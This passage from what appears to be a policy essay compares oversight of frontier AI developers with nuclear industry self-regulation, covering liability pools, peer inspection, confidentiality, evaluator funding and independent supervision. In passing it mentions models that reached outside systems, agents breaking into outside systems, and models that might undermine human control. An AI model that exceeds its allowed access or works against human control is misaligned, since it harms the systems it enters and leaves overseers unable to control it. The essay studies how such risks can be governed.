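The US government can threaten a frontier developer, as it showed in June 2026 when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. But a nuclear operator knows which rules it has to follow to avoid a shutdown, while Anthropic never got a public explanation for the suspension. A threat makes developers cooperate with an evaluator only if a bad evaluation makes government action more likely and a good one makes it less likely. The June suspension was not tied to evaluations in this way, and the White House accord specifies no penalty. The government therefore has the power this condition requires but mostly doesn't use it in the way the condition requires.

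Shared losses are less certain among AI developers. After several developers disclosed that their models had reached outside systems, six companies signed the same accord, which suggests that one company's incident can lead to demands on the rest. But developers also compete for customers, who could switch to a rival while Anthropic's models were offline. A utility couldn't win Three Mile Island's customers by running a safer reactor. A small loss of trust in one AI developer may therefore help the others, even if a catastrophe would hurt them all.

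Congress could increase the shared losses with a pool like the one for nuclear accidents. Suppose five developers had to split equally any damages above $1 billion from an accident at one of them. After a $10 billion accident, each would owe the pool $1.8 billion. Each would have a strong reason to find out how carefully its rivals tested their models. Government insurance wouldn't have this effect, because the rivals wouldn't bear the loss.

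A pool could also give developers a common interest in hiding incidents. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by changing what the public thinks instead of fixing the problem. A pool would therefore make developers safer only if the law required them to report incidents.

INPO's central method, inspection by people from other companies, would probably work badly in AI. Anthropic removed information from METR's report to keep it from competitors, and an inspector from OpenAI or Google would work for one of those competitors. With only five companies, an inspector who wrote a harsh review could also expect one in return. Thomas proposes a more limited exchange, modeled on a NERC committee. Each developer would appoint a safety officer, and the officers would meet across companies and report emerging risks directly to the self-regulatory organization's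 board. They could hold a professional license that stayed with them when they changed jobs. This might create some of the professional loyalty that INPO relies on without opening every company's research to its rivals.

Confidentiality like INPO's would also be riskier in AI. INPO keeps its reports on nuclear plants confidential, but the public can still read the NRC's inspection reports. An outside evaluator's published findings are often the only independent information about a frontier model, so making them confidential would leave the public with little besides the developer's account.

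The United States doesn't yet have a supervisor able to check the private evaluators' work at scale. Even after its cuts, the NRC plans to keep at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. CAISI's appropriation for fiscal 2026 would pay for about 22 people in total, and INPO's budget is 11 times that appropriation. An AI equivalent of INPO with that budget would have far more expertise than its supervisor, the reverse of the situation in nuclear power. Britain's AISI comes closer to meeting this condition, but it doesn't supervise a private regulator.

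Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so the auditors' funding isn't independent. A common fund would be better, but it would still leave the evaluator more dependent on each company than INPO is. Each of INPO's 22 members provides an average of 4.5% of its dues. If five developers paid equally, each would provide 20%, and the loss of one could force the evaluator to cut staff. Funding from a levy on computing power would reduce this problem.

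Frontier AI most clearly fails the condition that the technology change slowly or be well understood. In the two years between INPO visits to a nuclear plant, a developer that released a model every 75 days would release nine or ten. Nuclear engineers can count emergency shutdowns, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic in-depth assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes most quickly. INPO has moved toward this by monitoring plants between visits. An evaluator could probably use INPO's approach to judge whether a developer's staff can report a danger and whether managers act on it, but this would not show whether a particular model is dangerous.

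New technology is now testing INPO. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the other eight said it was too early to commit to a framework built around larger reactors. These companies don't yet run commercial plants, so some may join later. But they depend much less on existing reactors than the established utilities do, and they have less experience of INPO's benefits.

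### Lasting but weak

An arrangement can also last because it requires very little of anyone. NERC's voluntary system lasted 35 years before the 2003 blackout, despite earlier blackouts with similar causes. Responsible Care ran for about a decade without sanctions or outside checks. Neither lost much authority to a public agency in those years, so a study that measured only such losses would have counted both as successes.

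Stability has some value. Evaluators need time to learn how a company works, and developers are more likely to build good safety systems if the rules don't change with every administration. Frequent reorganization would also make it hard to tell whether any arrangement was working. But these benefits depend on the arrangement being reasonably good. If an AI auditor can check only whether a company followed its own policy, keeping that role unchanged for 20 years would preserve the auditor's authority but might not protect the public.

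King and Lenox could expose Responsible Care's weakness because federal law made members and nonmembers report the same emissions. They didn't have to rely on the association's account or get its permission to study the program. A comparable law for AI would require every developer, whether or not it had joined a private scheme, to publish figures measured the same way, such as how often its agents broke into outside systems.
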